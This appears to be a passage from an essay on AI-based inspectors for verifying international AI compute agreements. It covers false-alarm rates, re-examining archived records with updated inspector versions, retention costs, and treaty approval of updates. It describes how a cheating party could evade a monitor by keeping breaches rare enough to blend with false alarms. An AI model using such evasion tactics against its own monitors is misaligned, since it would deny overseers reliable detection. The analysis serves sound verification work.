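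False alarms are another problem. Cankaya warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if one side treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation, but that cheating becomes safer if a party can dismiss anything suspicious as a malfunction. In the draft, Cankaya calls for tests to find the usual causes of false alarms, and for an agreed procedure for attributing each anomaly to error or malice.

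In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the online discussion of the draft, readers doubted that this would be enough. One argued that a cheater could succeed without evading the checks, by keeping its breaches rare enough to blend in with the false alarms, so that the other side would learn to ignore both.

The objection is serious even for a fairly accurate inspector. Suppose it checks 300 records a month and wrongly flags 1% of the allowed ones. If nobody cheats, it will raise about three false alarms in an average month and four or more in about a third of months. One real breach would hardly stand out in the monthly total, so investigators would have to examine each flag separately.

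Frequent updates could make this worse. Each new version has its own error rates, so a rise in flags after an update might come from the party's conduct or from the new version. The parties could learn what a version's false alarms look like only if they kept it long enough to see some. This is a reason to update less often than the decay model alone would suggest.

### Checking old records with a newer inspector

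Updating a spam filter does not undo sales the spammer has already made. An agreement can make later detection more effective if the parties keep their records.

In Cankaya's design, devices on the inspected party's data centre network hash the traffic and send the hashes to the other party, while the inspected party keeps the data. At any later date, the other party can choose some of the hashes, and the inspected party must supply the matching data to an isolated group of computers on its own premises. The inspected party fails the check if the data are missing or don't match. Newer software can therefore examine old activity, so a cheater has to guess what that software will be able to recognise and can't find out from a private copy of today's inspector.

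Suppose an inspector at its floor catches 50% of breaches, and a later version catches 60% of the ones the first missed. Together they catch 80%, the same share as if the floor were raised to 80%, but the later version's detections come late.

An updated inspector can examine past activity only if the records still exist. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might store confidential data for only a few days to protect it. If the parties kept records for seven days and updated the inspector every 30, a new version could examine less than a quarter of the activity since the previous one. Keeping records for a year should cost well under 1% as much as running the AI system, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data from its use for a month would cost on the order of 0.01%.

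Other proposals involve more limited records. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of an organisation's code, which inspectors could audit later. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters produce tamper-evident records, some of which would go to a jointly run secretariat. Such records reveal less than a full archive, but they may leave out what a future inspector would need.

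Late detection may not be enough for some breaches. War on the Rocks considers the possibility that a large enough lead in AI would give one side a lasting and decisive advantage. A party that expected such an advantage might not care if the other side discovered the breach a year later, so the first inspection matters most for breaches of that kind.

Each review of an archive also produces new false alarms. A version that wrongly flags 0.1% of allowed records would produce about 1,000 false alarms from a million old ones. The parties could limit this by having the new version review only a random sample, and by judging each record under the rules in force when it was created.

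### Who has to agree to an update

Updates to an AI inspector may need the consent of the parties it inspects. Past arms control treaties give some idea of who would control it. Uppsala University (2026) found that the parties inspect each other in 95% of treaties between two states. Inspectors from an institution appear in 47.4% of treaties among three or more states, compared with 4.9% of two-state treaties. An institution could have standing authority to issue updates, whereas two rivals would probably have to approve each one, which would lengthen the response time.

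Cankaya's design would also make it hard to release a new version in stages, the way CrowdStrike now does. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by each party and one by a third party, must reach the same verdict before any report leaves the building. If one set received the update early, its verdicts might differ from the others' and block the reports.

The parties could agree in advance on two kinds of update, scheduled and urgent. Scheduled versions, each with the expiry date suggested earlier, would deal with gradual decay. With a time constant of 180 days, a new version every three months would keep average detection at about 0.85 if approval were immediate. For urgent fixes, the parties could approve a test instead of each version. A new version would take effect automatically if it detected an evasion that outside testers had demonstrated and gave the same verdicts as the old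 version on an agreed set of permitted records.
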